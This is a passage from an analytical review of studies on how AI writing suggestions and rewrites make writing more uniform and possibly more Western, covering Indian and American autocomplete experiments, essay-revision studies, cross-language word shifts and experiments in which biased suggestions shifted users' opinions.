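Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 can't show which group's writing shifted. The last two rows of the table therefore compare each group's AI-assisted texts with the other's unaided ones. With AI, Indians' writing moved more toward unaided American writing (d = 0.22) than Americans' writing did toward unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI may push Indians toward Western styles more than it pushes Americans toward Indian ones.

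However, they tested each increase separately and did not test the difference between them. If the scores varied about as much here as in the other comparisons, the two effect sizes correspond to increases of roughly 0.026 and 0.014 in average similarity. The evidence for Westernisation in these embeddings would then be a difference of about 0.01, measured on a few dozen people per group.

The gap could also be real without the model being especially American, because Indians used more AI text. On the line of styles introduced earlier, unaided Indian writing is at 0 and unaided American writing is at 10. If the model is halfway, at 5, and Indians move 53% of the way to it and Americans 42%, Indian writing lands at 2.65 and American writing at 7.9. Indians with AI are then 7.35 from unaided Americans, while Americans with AI are 7.9 from unaided Indians, so Indians seem to have been Westernised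 even though the model is equally far from both styles.

GPT-4o probably wasn't neutral between Indian and American styles, since its first suggestions were pizza, sushi and Christmas. But the similarity scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the model leaned Western or was neutral and used more heavily.

### Guessing the writer's country

The researchers also trained two simple classifiers to predict a writer's country from the embedding of a text, one for unaided texts and one for AI-assisted texts. For each classifier, they split the texts into 20 parts and tested it on each part in turn after training it on the other 19. Average accuracy was 90.6% on unaided texts and 83.5% on AI-assisted ones (p = 0.03).

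That drop might only mean that Indians mentioned fewer Indian things when they used AI. To check, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test with random selections from the 3,072 numbers in each embedding, using as few as 12 at a time. They reasoned that a small selection might omit the numbers that represent Indian dishes and festivals. Accuracy was still lower with AI. This check is not very convincing, because an embedding usually spreads information about a topic over many numbers, so a random selection probably still contains some information about dishes and festivals.

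The leave request is a much better check. When the researchers used only these emails, the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Of the 65 people who wrote with AI, 36 were Indian, so labeling everyone Indian would be correct for 36 people (55%), and the classifier was correct for only about 39. The suggestions had removed nearly everything in the emails that allowed this classifier to tell Indians from Americans.

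This is the strongest result in the experiment. Each person wrote only one email, so no writer is counted more than once. The published effect size of 3.56 overstates the evidence because it compares the drop with the variation between a few test rounds, not between people. But the drop is almost three standard errors by a rough calculation from the number of correct answers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

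The emails showed the largest loss of national difference, but they are better evidence of homogenisation than of Westernisation. The model's most common suggestions for this task included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which Agarwal and colleagues describe as generic, in contrast to the Western bias they found for food and festivals. A classifier would have the same trouble telling Indian and American emails apart if Indians had adopted American habits or if both groups had adopted the same office template.

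### Vocabulary and grammar

On one measure, the type-token ratio, AI changed the Indian texts but not the American ones. This ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, so "the cat saw the dog" scores 4/5, or 0.8. Without AI, Indian texts had a lower average ratio than American ones (d = 0.41). With AI, the Indian average rose and the gap almost disappeared (d = 0.04).

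This fits a model whose vocabulary is about as varied as an educated American's. However, a varied vocabulary isn't particularly American, and an English teacher or a thesaurus might have had the same effect on the Indian texts. It also isn't obvious that the change is a loss. Indians giving up their own expressions for American ones would be a clearer case of Westernisation, but a count of different words can't detect that.

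A related objection is that the AI merely corrected the mistakes of people writing in a second language. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with LanguageTool, a program that checks text against more than 6,000 grammar rules. They switched off its spelling rules because these flagged Indian names as errors. Errors fell by a similar amount in both countries, and the drop was statistically significant only for Americans. The researchers argue that if corrections were the main reason for the convergence, Indian texts should have lost more errors than American ones.

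That is a reasonable reply to the narrow objection that the AI only fixed grammar. But a program that checks for grammatical errors misses phrasing that is correct but unusual in America. "Kindly do the needful", for example, is a familiar request in Indian offices. Replacing it with "Please let me know if you have any questions" makes the email less Indian without correcting any error. Changes like this could be the stylistic loss that concerns the researchers, or they could be help that a hurried second-language writer welcomes.

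### What happened to festivals and food

Embeddings don't show which details are missing from an essay, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared essays on the same subjects. The Diwali and biryani passages quoted earlier come from this comparison. They report that other essays on these subjects differed in the same way, with people describing specific activities and regional recipes when they wrote unaided, but writing about celebration in general and using stock words such as "aromatic" when they had AI suggestions. The researchers think the stock words reflect a Western view of Indian food, because they present an everyday dish as exotic.

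The paper's appendix has more pairs of essays. In a pair about Onam, a harvest festival in Kerala, the unaided writer explains that the feast includes meat or fish in the north of the state but is mainly vegetarian elsewhere. The same essay mentions two kinds of payasam, a sweet pudding, and gives the Malayalam word for the new clothes that people wear. The essay written with AI mentions flowers, "traditional attire" and cultural events. In a pair about dosa, a South Indian pancake, the unaided writer lists the ingredients of the chutneys, while the writer with AI calls dosa a popular choice "in India and beyond".

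Other pairs in the same appendix fit the pattern less well. Someone writing with AI about Pongal, a Tamil harvest festival, mentions kolams, the patterns people draw on the ground outside their homes. The unaided writer mentions only "drawing colours on the grounds". An AI-assisted essay about Ugadi, a new year festival, describes a ritual bath, prayers at home and a special dish the family offers to the gods before eating it, and is at least as specific as the unaided essay. The unaided essay about dosa also explains a term for outsiders ("lentil soup called sambar"), so an explanatory tone doesn't have to come from an AI. Participants may have expected foreign readers.

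Like the Diwali essays, these pairs come from different writers, so they illustrate the loss of detail without showing how common it is. Indian readers could help measure that by marking the specific details in all 240 Indian texts without knowing which ones were written with AI.

### Choices of food, festival and public figure

Suggestions might also change what people write about. The researchers compared the choices of Indians who wrote with and without AI:

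| Choice | Without AI (24 people) | With AI (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi as favourite food | 0 | 3 |
| Christmas as favourite festival | 3 (12.5%) | 5 (13.9%) |
| An Indian as favourite public figure | 13 (54%) | 23 (64%) |

The last figure differs from the one in the text of the paper, where Agarwal and colleagues report that 16 of the 36 people with AI (44%) chose an Indian. Their appendix lists every choice, and it contains 16 different Indian names. But five people chose the actor Shah Rukh Khan and four chose the former president A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, so 23 people chose an Indian. The share of Indian choices therefore went up with AI, not down.

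These differences are too small to mean much. If AI had no effect on the choice of food, all three sushi essays would still fall in the larger group about one time in five. The researchers warn that the numbers are small and say only that preferences may have changed, but they later write of AI "changing cultural preferences" as if the experiment had shown it.

The lack of an effect is more striking given which public figures the model suggested. Its first suggestion was a Western figure for all but one of the Indian participants, and none of them ended up writing about the first person suggested. The model often kept suggesting other names after a participant had begun typing the right one. Most participants evidently knew whom they wanted to write about and kept typing until the model suggested that person. They seem to have cared much less about particular phrases, which may be why the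 suggestions affected their descriptions more than their choice of subject.

### Reliance as a cause or a confounder

Agarwal and colleagues consider Indians' greater use of AI text a finding in itself, even if it is the only reason their writing changed more than Americans' did. They cite research in which people outside the West trusted AI more than Americans did, and they argue that removing such differences from the analysis would hide the resulting harm.

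The reply works if the question is what happens when a company switches on suggestions in India. Indians were randomly assigned to write with or without AI, so the difference between the two groups measures the whole effect of offering it, including the effect of how readily people accept suggestions. The reply gives weaker support to the claim that a Western-centric model caused the change. If heavier use is the main cause, a model with no cultural leaning would also make Indian writing less distinctive, and replacing pizza with dosa in the suggestions would do little to prevent it.

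Heavier use could come from language ability rather than trust. Agarwal and colleagues raise this possibility, citing Buschek and colleagues' finding that non-native speakers benefited more. An experiment could separate the two explanations by recruiting Indians who grew up speaking English, or by letting each group write in its own language.

### Later experiments

No published study appears to have repeated the whole experiment with a newer model or with people from other countries. Several later studies repeat parts of it.

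Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the tasks and the GPT-4o suggestions for 73 Indians and 76 Americans. They mainly tested whether people rely less on an AI after seeing a chart of its supposed values. Indians again relied on the AI more than Americans did, and the difference was larger than before. AI text made up 44% of the average Indian essay and 18% of the average American one. Among the 40 people who saw no chart, the figures were 51% and 22%. Indians and Americans modified suggestions at similar rates (7.9% and 6.0%), which adds to the doubts about the earlier claim that Indians had to change them more.

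The American figure of 22% is about half of what Agarwal and colleagues found with the same model, possibly because Gao and colleagues told people they were collecting personal stories from around the world to discourage them from leaving the writing to the AI. If so, reliance depends a good deal on what people think the writing is for, and people may rely on the AI more when they are paid a flat fee for four short essays than when they write a letter to a friend. Everyone in the later study had suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made the writing more Western.

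*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tasks with Sarvam-M, a model that the Indian company Sarvam adapted from a French one. It compared essays by 29 Indians who used Sarvam-M with essays by 24 who wrote unaided and 36 who used GPT-4o. The last two groups are the same sizes as the Indian groups in the first experiment, so the researchers probably reused those essays rather than replicating the GPT-4o results.

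In *Fluent but Foreign*, essays written with Sarvam-M, a model made for Indians, had an average similarity of 0.575 to unaided Indian essays, compared with 0.559 for GPT-4o. This is a small improvement given the scores' standard deviation of 0.09. Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as a festival, but 92% of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. The study had no American participants, so it can't test whether either model moved Indian writing toward American writing.

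Sakai and colleagues ran the most similar test in another country, an email experiment with Japanese and American employees. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and used drafts from newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Employees of both nationalities changed their style while writing in their own languages, so such a shift doesn't require a second-language writer or a Western-leaning AI.

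Reliance also differed from the pattern in India. The Americans who used the drafts kept slightly more of the text than the Japanese did, at 94% to 95% of the final email compared with 87% to 90%. But 86 of 89 Japanese participants asked for a draft both times it was available, while only 89 of 139 Americans did. Some of the Americans who never asked for one said that they wanted to write what they really felt, or that they didn't trust AI with delicate matters. Sakai and colleagues' main analysis excluded everyone who skipped a draft, so the results describe people who were willing to use one. The AI also wrote complete drafts of difficult emails to a supervisor, which replace much more of a person's writing than a ten-word suggestion does.

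## What happens when AI rewrites a finished text, and to writing at large

People who write with inline suggestions still type much of the text themselves, and an AI phrase is added only if they press a key to accept it. But when a writer gives a model a finished draft to rewrite, the model returns a whole text, and its wording stays unless the writer rejects it.

This is why a request to fix the grammar can change much more than the grammar. A rule-based checker such as LanguageTool marks an error and leaves the rest alone. A language model normally generates the whole text again, one token at a time, and keeps the writer's words only where they are the most likely continuation. If training has made a smoother phrase more likely, that phrase can replace a correct one.

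### Human and AI revisions of the same essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared human and AI revisions of the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, 86 university students argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

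When asked for a general revision, the three models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings slightly and in many directions, while all three models moved them further and in much the same direction.

Some revisions changed the argument. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude, editing for grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready.

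The wording of the prompts affects how much these results show about light editing. In the condition they call "minimal", Abdulhai and colleagues told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so the 31% to 56% drop in pronouns is unsurprising. In the grammar condition, they did ask for a revision "for grammar", but in the main tests they also gave the model the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. Without those comments, the shift in the embeddings fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. Measured with a second encoder, again without comments, GPT-5 mini's shift was 0.051 for a grammar request and 0.240 for a rewrite. A plain grammar request therefore does change the text, but far less than the paper's headline results suggest.

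Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 relied heavily on the AI. The heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than essays by people without AI. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them.

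Chance did not decide who relied heavily on the AI, although the researchers describe the study as a randomised trial. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let the AI write for them, and would have written more neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

The third dataset is reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one that a detector classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews mentioned reproducibility more than twice as often, while people were 58% more likely to criticise a paper for being unclear. The average scores were 4.43 for AI and 4.13 for people, a gap of 0.3, though the paper's abstract gives it as a full point. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so the topics can't explain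 the difference.

### A narrower range of styles

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses far more texts to test whether rewriting makes different authors' styles more alike. It reports three studies of seven datasets, with over 880,000 texts in all. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in 2026.

In one experiment, researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and compared the variance of the scores before and after polishing.

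Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose five writers have complexity scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, the squared distances are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, and their average is 4. After an AI polishes the texts, the scores are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The mean is still 5, but the squared distances are now 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The variance has fallen by 50%, to 2, because the plainest writer has become less plain and the most elaborate one less elaborate. Scores of 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 would also have a variance of 2, so a fall in variance shows that writers have become more alike, but not what they have moved toward.

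Sourati and colleagues report that variance fell by 21% to 50%. Because variance uses squared distances, these percentages overstate the change a reader would see. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the scores, fell by about 11% to 29%. The results also depended on the model and the request. Variance fell in eleven of the main table's twelve combinations of model, request and type of text, and ten of those drops were significant. It rose by 23% in the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the research abstracts.

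The researchers conclude that polishing changed the style but kept the meaning, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. This is weak evidence, because some encoders give high scores even to unrelated texts, as Liu and Shu showed, and a reversed comparison like the one in the self-driving car essay may barely change an embedding.

They also looked for the same narrowing in text published between 2018 and 2024: 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 research abstracts and 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch, where the data stopped in 2023. In all three, variance declined relative to the earlier trend after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped predict later variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news.

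These trends fit the experiment, but they can't establish that AI was the cause. The abstracts were already growing more alike before ChatGPT. The Reddit prediction relies on a delay of up to 20 months, and only 24 months of data follow ChatGPT's release.

### Which signs of the author fade

Sourati and colleagues then tested whether polishing hides a writer's traits. They trained classifiers to predict writers' age, gender, political party, personality, empathy or moral values from the original texts, and applied the classifiers to the AI versions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the classifier's advantage over random guessing disappeared.

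| Trait | Original text | After AI rewriting | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Signs of the writer's age almost vanished, and the other traits became harder to detect. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so some signals may have survived in a form they couldn't detect. Losing these signals can also benefit writers by making it harder for an employer or a government to profile them.

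When the classifiers changed their answers, they tended to label authors as older, male, Democratic, more concerned with morality and less empathetic. Sourati and colleagues interpret this as a pull toward a dominant group, but the pattern may partly reflect the classifiers' default answers.

In the third study, the researchers examined the words behind these predictions. Women in the sample used more negative emotion words than men before rewriting (d = 0.25), but afterward the difference was small and no longer significant (d = 0.09). Other cues remained, such as the link between neuroticism and negative emotion words. The researchers mark each cue as significant or not, which makes some losses look bigger than they were. For example, they count the correlation between extraversion and pronouns as lost, although it only fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

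### Different people, different models, similar ideas

Besides rewriting, researchers have measured convergence in brainstorming, design and art. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. On average, AI made their work more alike. The effect was small but statistically significant, and publication bias did not explain it. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the size as d = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of works made with AI would be more alike than a random pair made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Agarwal and colleagues found effects of about the same size within each country.

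An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity (0.863), but it used only six observations, so the newer estimate is more dependable.

Convergence was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, rather than a more open task, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Essays and artworks also became slightly less diverse after AI tools became common, though few studies made this comparison.

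People might avoid this convergence by using different models. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested that idea with 22 language models and 102 people. Everyone listed creative uses for objects such as a fork, wrote chains of associated words and named ten words as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, the researchers used seven models from seven different companies. They measured variety as 1 minus the cosine similarity between two sets of answers, so a higher score means more varied answers:

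| Task | Seven models | People | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

Each model's answers were about as original as a typical person's, so reading a single set would give no reason to suspect a problem. The format of the answers explains some of the similarity. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the variety scores were 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for people. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the best score raised their variety on the first task to 0.576, still well below the human level.

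Using models from different companies hardly helped. In a version of the first task with more objects, five models from Meta's Llama family scored 0.441, and the seven unrelated models scored 0.445. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that ideas from different companies' models still cluster together and focus heavily on digital technology.

The effects are far larger here than in the meta-analysis, probably because the models were working alone. People who use AI reject some of its ideas and add their own, which preserves much of the variety.

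In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that AI makes the wording of texts more varied while making their ideas more alike. They tested this on the personal statements of 372,793 applicants to American universities. If they are right, Indians' AI-assisted essays could have lost content even though Agarwal and colleagues found that their vocabulary was richer.

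### The same favourite words in 34 languages

Most of this research is on English, but Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked across languages for words that AI uses more often than people do in news writing. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, had GPT-4.1 mini complete each one from its first half, and compared the first twelve words of the AI continuation with those of the original. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 AI continuations and 16 human ones, more than 300 times as often.

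Words with similar meanings were overused in many languages. Verbs such as "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns such as "importance" in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18.

Juzek tracked the top 20 of these words for each language in published news to see whether journalists had begun to use them more. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. On average, it rose by 15.1%, while the use of words that AI and people use at the same rate fell by 4.5%. The increase was 89% in Romanian, 71% in German and 25.5% in English. The largest falls were in Persian (33%), Japanese (30%) and Korean (22%).

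The rise is hard to attribute entirely to AI. The collection of news sites changes from year to year and doesn't record which site a sentence came from, so a new source could raise or lower a count. Some of the words were also slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT. AI models also differ in their word preferences. In English, Claude Haiku's were close to GPT-4.1 mini's (a correlation of 0.85), but Gemini's were much less so (0.46). Juzek points out that sharing a few favourite words doesn't mean that whole languages are becoming more alike.

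### Evidence of a Western direction

Unlike the experiment with Indians and Americans, none of these studies compares how far Western and non-Western writers move toward each other. They are therefore evidence of homogenisation, but not of Westernisation.

The shift toward older, male and Democratic authors comes closest to showing a direction. It fits part of the "WHELM" profile that researchers at USC Dornsife describe, which is unsurprising since Sourati and Morteza Dehghani worked on both. But Democrat and Republican are both American categories, so a move from one to the other doesn't make a text more American.

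One possible explanation for Juzek's results is that models learn their preferences mostly from English text and English-speaking raters, then carry them into other languages. This influence of English-language training would not make Romanian news read like ordinary English news, because English-speaking journalists hardly used "emphasize" either, and their writing has shifted in the same direction.

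The American essays about money are another sign that the AI's style isn't simply American. The essays written with heavy use of AI formed their own cluster, apart from those Americans had written unaided. The mapping method can exaggerate gaps between clusters, but a different method showed the same pattern in the students' essays about cars. There, the AI versions fell in an area that contained no human essays.

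The earlier comparison placed the model's style on a line between Indian and American writing. These results suggest that its style also differs from both in ways that line doesn't capture. It could still be closer to American writing, in which case Indian writers would have more to lose because their style would have to change more to match the model's.

### AI output as training data

Even a small effect could grow over successive generations of models. The argument is that models produce a narrower range of text than people do, people publish that text, and developers train the next models on it, which makes those models narrower still. Dehghani says in the USC Dornsife article that "the cycle reinforces itself", and Sourati and colleagues expect the narrowing to intensify for the same reason, but neither they nor Dehghani tested this.

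Parts of the argument have support. Peter and colleagues cite several studies in which models lost diversity when trained on AI output, including a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They also cite a comparison of 27 models whose answers contained a narrower set of claims than basic web searches. Andrew Peterson calls the possible long-term result "knowledge collapse", in which the range of information available to people keeps shrinking.

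How much variety is lost when AI models train on AI-written text depends on how much varied human writing is still added to the training data. Suppose a model's output has 80% of the variance of its training text. If each new model learned only from the previous model's output, 0.8^5, or 33%, of the original variance would remain after five rounds. Now suppose that half of each training set is new human writing as varied as the original text, and that the human and AI texts have the same average. The variance of the training set then falls to 90%, 86% and 84% of the original over the first three rounds, and eventually settles at 83%. If only a quarter is human writing, it settles at 62.5%.

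The invented numbers show that a loop can make writing less varied without removing all variety. Developers also select and filter their training text, so they can limit how much AI output it contains, although many deliberately train on other models' answers.

The calculation assumes that human writing stays as varied as before, which may be too optimistic. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that after people use AI, their ideas remain more alike in later tasks done without it, though few studies have tested this. Juzek suggests that human writing may also become less varied as people who keep reading words that AI overuses come to find them natural and use them too.

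A loop would also repeat whatever cultural defaults the models start with. Generic AI descriptions could soon outnumber specific ones for a festival that appears in only a few thousand web pages, while it would take far more of them to outnumber the specific descriptions of Christmas.

### Do cultures resist sameness?

Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, argues that globalisation has reduced diversity on some large-scale measures, such as the number of languages, but that new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. Liu Xia (2026) summarises his argument in *AI与人* ("AI and people"), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*. Liu adds that people want to be distinctive, and that more of them now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

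The history of languages supports only part of this. The Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) reports that people may have used tens of thousands of languages at the peak, 1,000 to 3,000 years ago, compared with roughly 7,500 today, and that the decline began well before European colonial expansion. The loss of diversity therefore started long before AI. But this history also shows that diversity can fall for centuries even though people want to be different. New cultures also don't replace the ones that disappear. An online subculture with its own slang adds to the world's variety, but it doesn't preserve what a family in Kerala knows about Onam.

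There is some evidence that people avoid AI's style. Juzek cites research suggesting that the most notorious AI words may decline once the public starts to mock them, while other words that AI favours continue to spread. Writers can easily drop a mocked word such as "delve", but a missing pronoun, a softened opinion or a vaguer description of a festival is harder to resist because nobody has taught readers to recognise these as signs of AI.

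## Whether users notice the change

Agarwal and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed AI changing their writing, although they describe AI as "silently erasing" non-Western styles. They logged which suggestions each participant saw, accepted and rejected, then asked about demographics and ten personal values. The survey they describe has no question about whether the suggestions seemed foreign or whether participants thought their writing had changed. Researchers often write as if people don't notice such changes, but in this study that idea is an inference from the suggestions Indian participants accepted.

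Writers who accept a suggestion may have noticed that it changes what they were going to write. The paper's first illustration shows someone who was going to name the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan, sees Sylvester Stallone suggested, and decides that Stallone will do. The logs would look the same if this writer hadn't noticed the change.

Sakai and colleagues found that Japanese and American employees kept most of the text in drafts that clashed with their own style, but say it is unclear whether people notice such a mismatch and accept it or miss it. The closest direct evidence concerns people's opinions rather than their culture.

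### Experiments with biased suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant biased for or against it (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

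Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work to five other topics in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). They also tested whether people notice the influence and whether warnings prevent it. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants in all (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

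In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the Tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, so that people wouldn't guess its purpose.

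On a five-point scale, people who wrote with AI suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. Reading the arguments in a list had a weaker effect, so the shift didn't come only from learning new arguments.

The second experiment measured how each person's opinions changed. Its 1,097 participants gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the AI completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw suggestions moved from their earlier opinions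 toward the AI's, while people who wrote unaided did not shift.

About three-quarters of the people with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Dolan reports that most also said the assistant had not influenced their thinking or arguments.

These answers are good evidence that many people didn't recognise the bias, but weaker evidence about whether each person misjudged its influence on them. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved by half a point, or that half the people moved by a full point and the rest didn't move. In the second case, those who didn't move would be right to deny any influence. "Reasonable and balanced" also combines two judgments, and someone who agreed with the suggestions might call them reasonable while seeing that they all favoured one side.

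About 30% of the people who saw suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, yet their opinions still shifted. These people chose to accept nothing, so random assignment doesn't make them comparable with the group that wrote unaided. But people who disagreed with the suggestions were probably the most likely to reject every one, which would make a shift toward the AI's position harder to detect. The result therefore suggests that just reading suggestions can influence someone's opinion.

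In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning may have to appear beside the suggestions while people are writing.

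*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a tool that shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles an AI suggestion. Writers who tried it used the display to monitor how much they were reusing and decide when to paraphrase. However, a paraphrased essay can still leave out the same details as the AI's version.

### How much carries over to cultural style

The opinion experiments used a tool much like the one in the experiment with Indians and Americans, so people probably felt about as much in control of their writing. The mechanism may be different, though. Dolan lists three possible explanations for the change in opinions: people adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or think of one side's arguments more easily because of the suggestions.

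Only the last of these has an obvious counterpart in writing about one's culture. Someone who keeps reading about family gatherings and joy may think less about lamps and cows. But writing a bland essay about Diwali wouldn't lead someone to conclude that they don't worship Lakshmi.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a change in people's opinions after they had finished writing, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found a change in the texts people wrote with AI. Sakai and colleagues say that finding out whether people keep the AI's style when they later write alone would require following them over time.

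Users may find cultural shifts easier or harder to notice than biased arguments. Most people know their own festivals better than they know the arguments about fracking, which should help them spot mistakes. But the researchers made the political suggestions deliberately one-sided, while a cultural default may appear only as a slightly vague phrase.

The earlier finding that warnings failed may not apply here either. Writers can't easily forget an argument after being warned, but they can add a cultural detail the AI left out, such as the name of a goddess. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that information about an AI can change how people write. Before writing, some participants in their experiment saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs.

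Among people who saw the chart before answering any questions about their own values, AI text made up 24% of their essays, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. Their essays were also less alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.46 compared with 0.53. With other versions of the chart, where people answered the values questions first or saw their own answers beside the AI's, the drop in AI text was smaller and not statistically significant, and the essays were more alike than those by people who saw no chart.

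Even the evidence for the successful version is weaker than it looks, because the significance test treated each person's two essays as independent. The study also measured how much people relied on the AI, not whether they noticed a cultural shift. Gao and colleagues found that most suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked mainly by reminding writers that the AI's words were not their own. Relying less on the AI doesn't guarantee less influence, since people in the opinion experiment who accepted no suggestions still shifted their views.

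### Why a shift is hard to see

People tend to judge a suggestion by whether they agree with it rather than whether they would have written it. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States and Britain who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. The interviewer replayed each session and paused it at certain moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, to ask what the writer had been thinking. One participant accepted suggestions because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say".

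Whether users agree with AI-generated text is a poor test of whether it has lost cultural detail. An Indian writer has no reason to disagree that biryani has "rich flavors and spices", and the phrase doesn't show that it has replaced a mention of nutmeg and date chutney. Good prose makes the text easier to accept. Several of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed admired the AI's sentences, and one took their polish as a sign that the AI knew the subject. Someone writing in a second language might also see a standard American phrase as a correction.

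Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One said they had not been influenced because they had turned down some suggestions. But writers could choose only among the ideas they saw. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, in which some people used an assistant critical of social media. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of that assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text its users produced.

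The influence seems to extend to what people typed themselves. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Some of this association must arise because an AI is more likely to suggest text about a topic, such as addiction, to someone who has already begun writing about it. But people with the positive assistant wrote about different topics from people with the critical one, which is harder to explain without the AI's influence.

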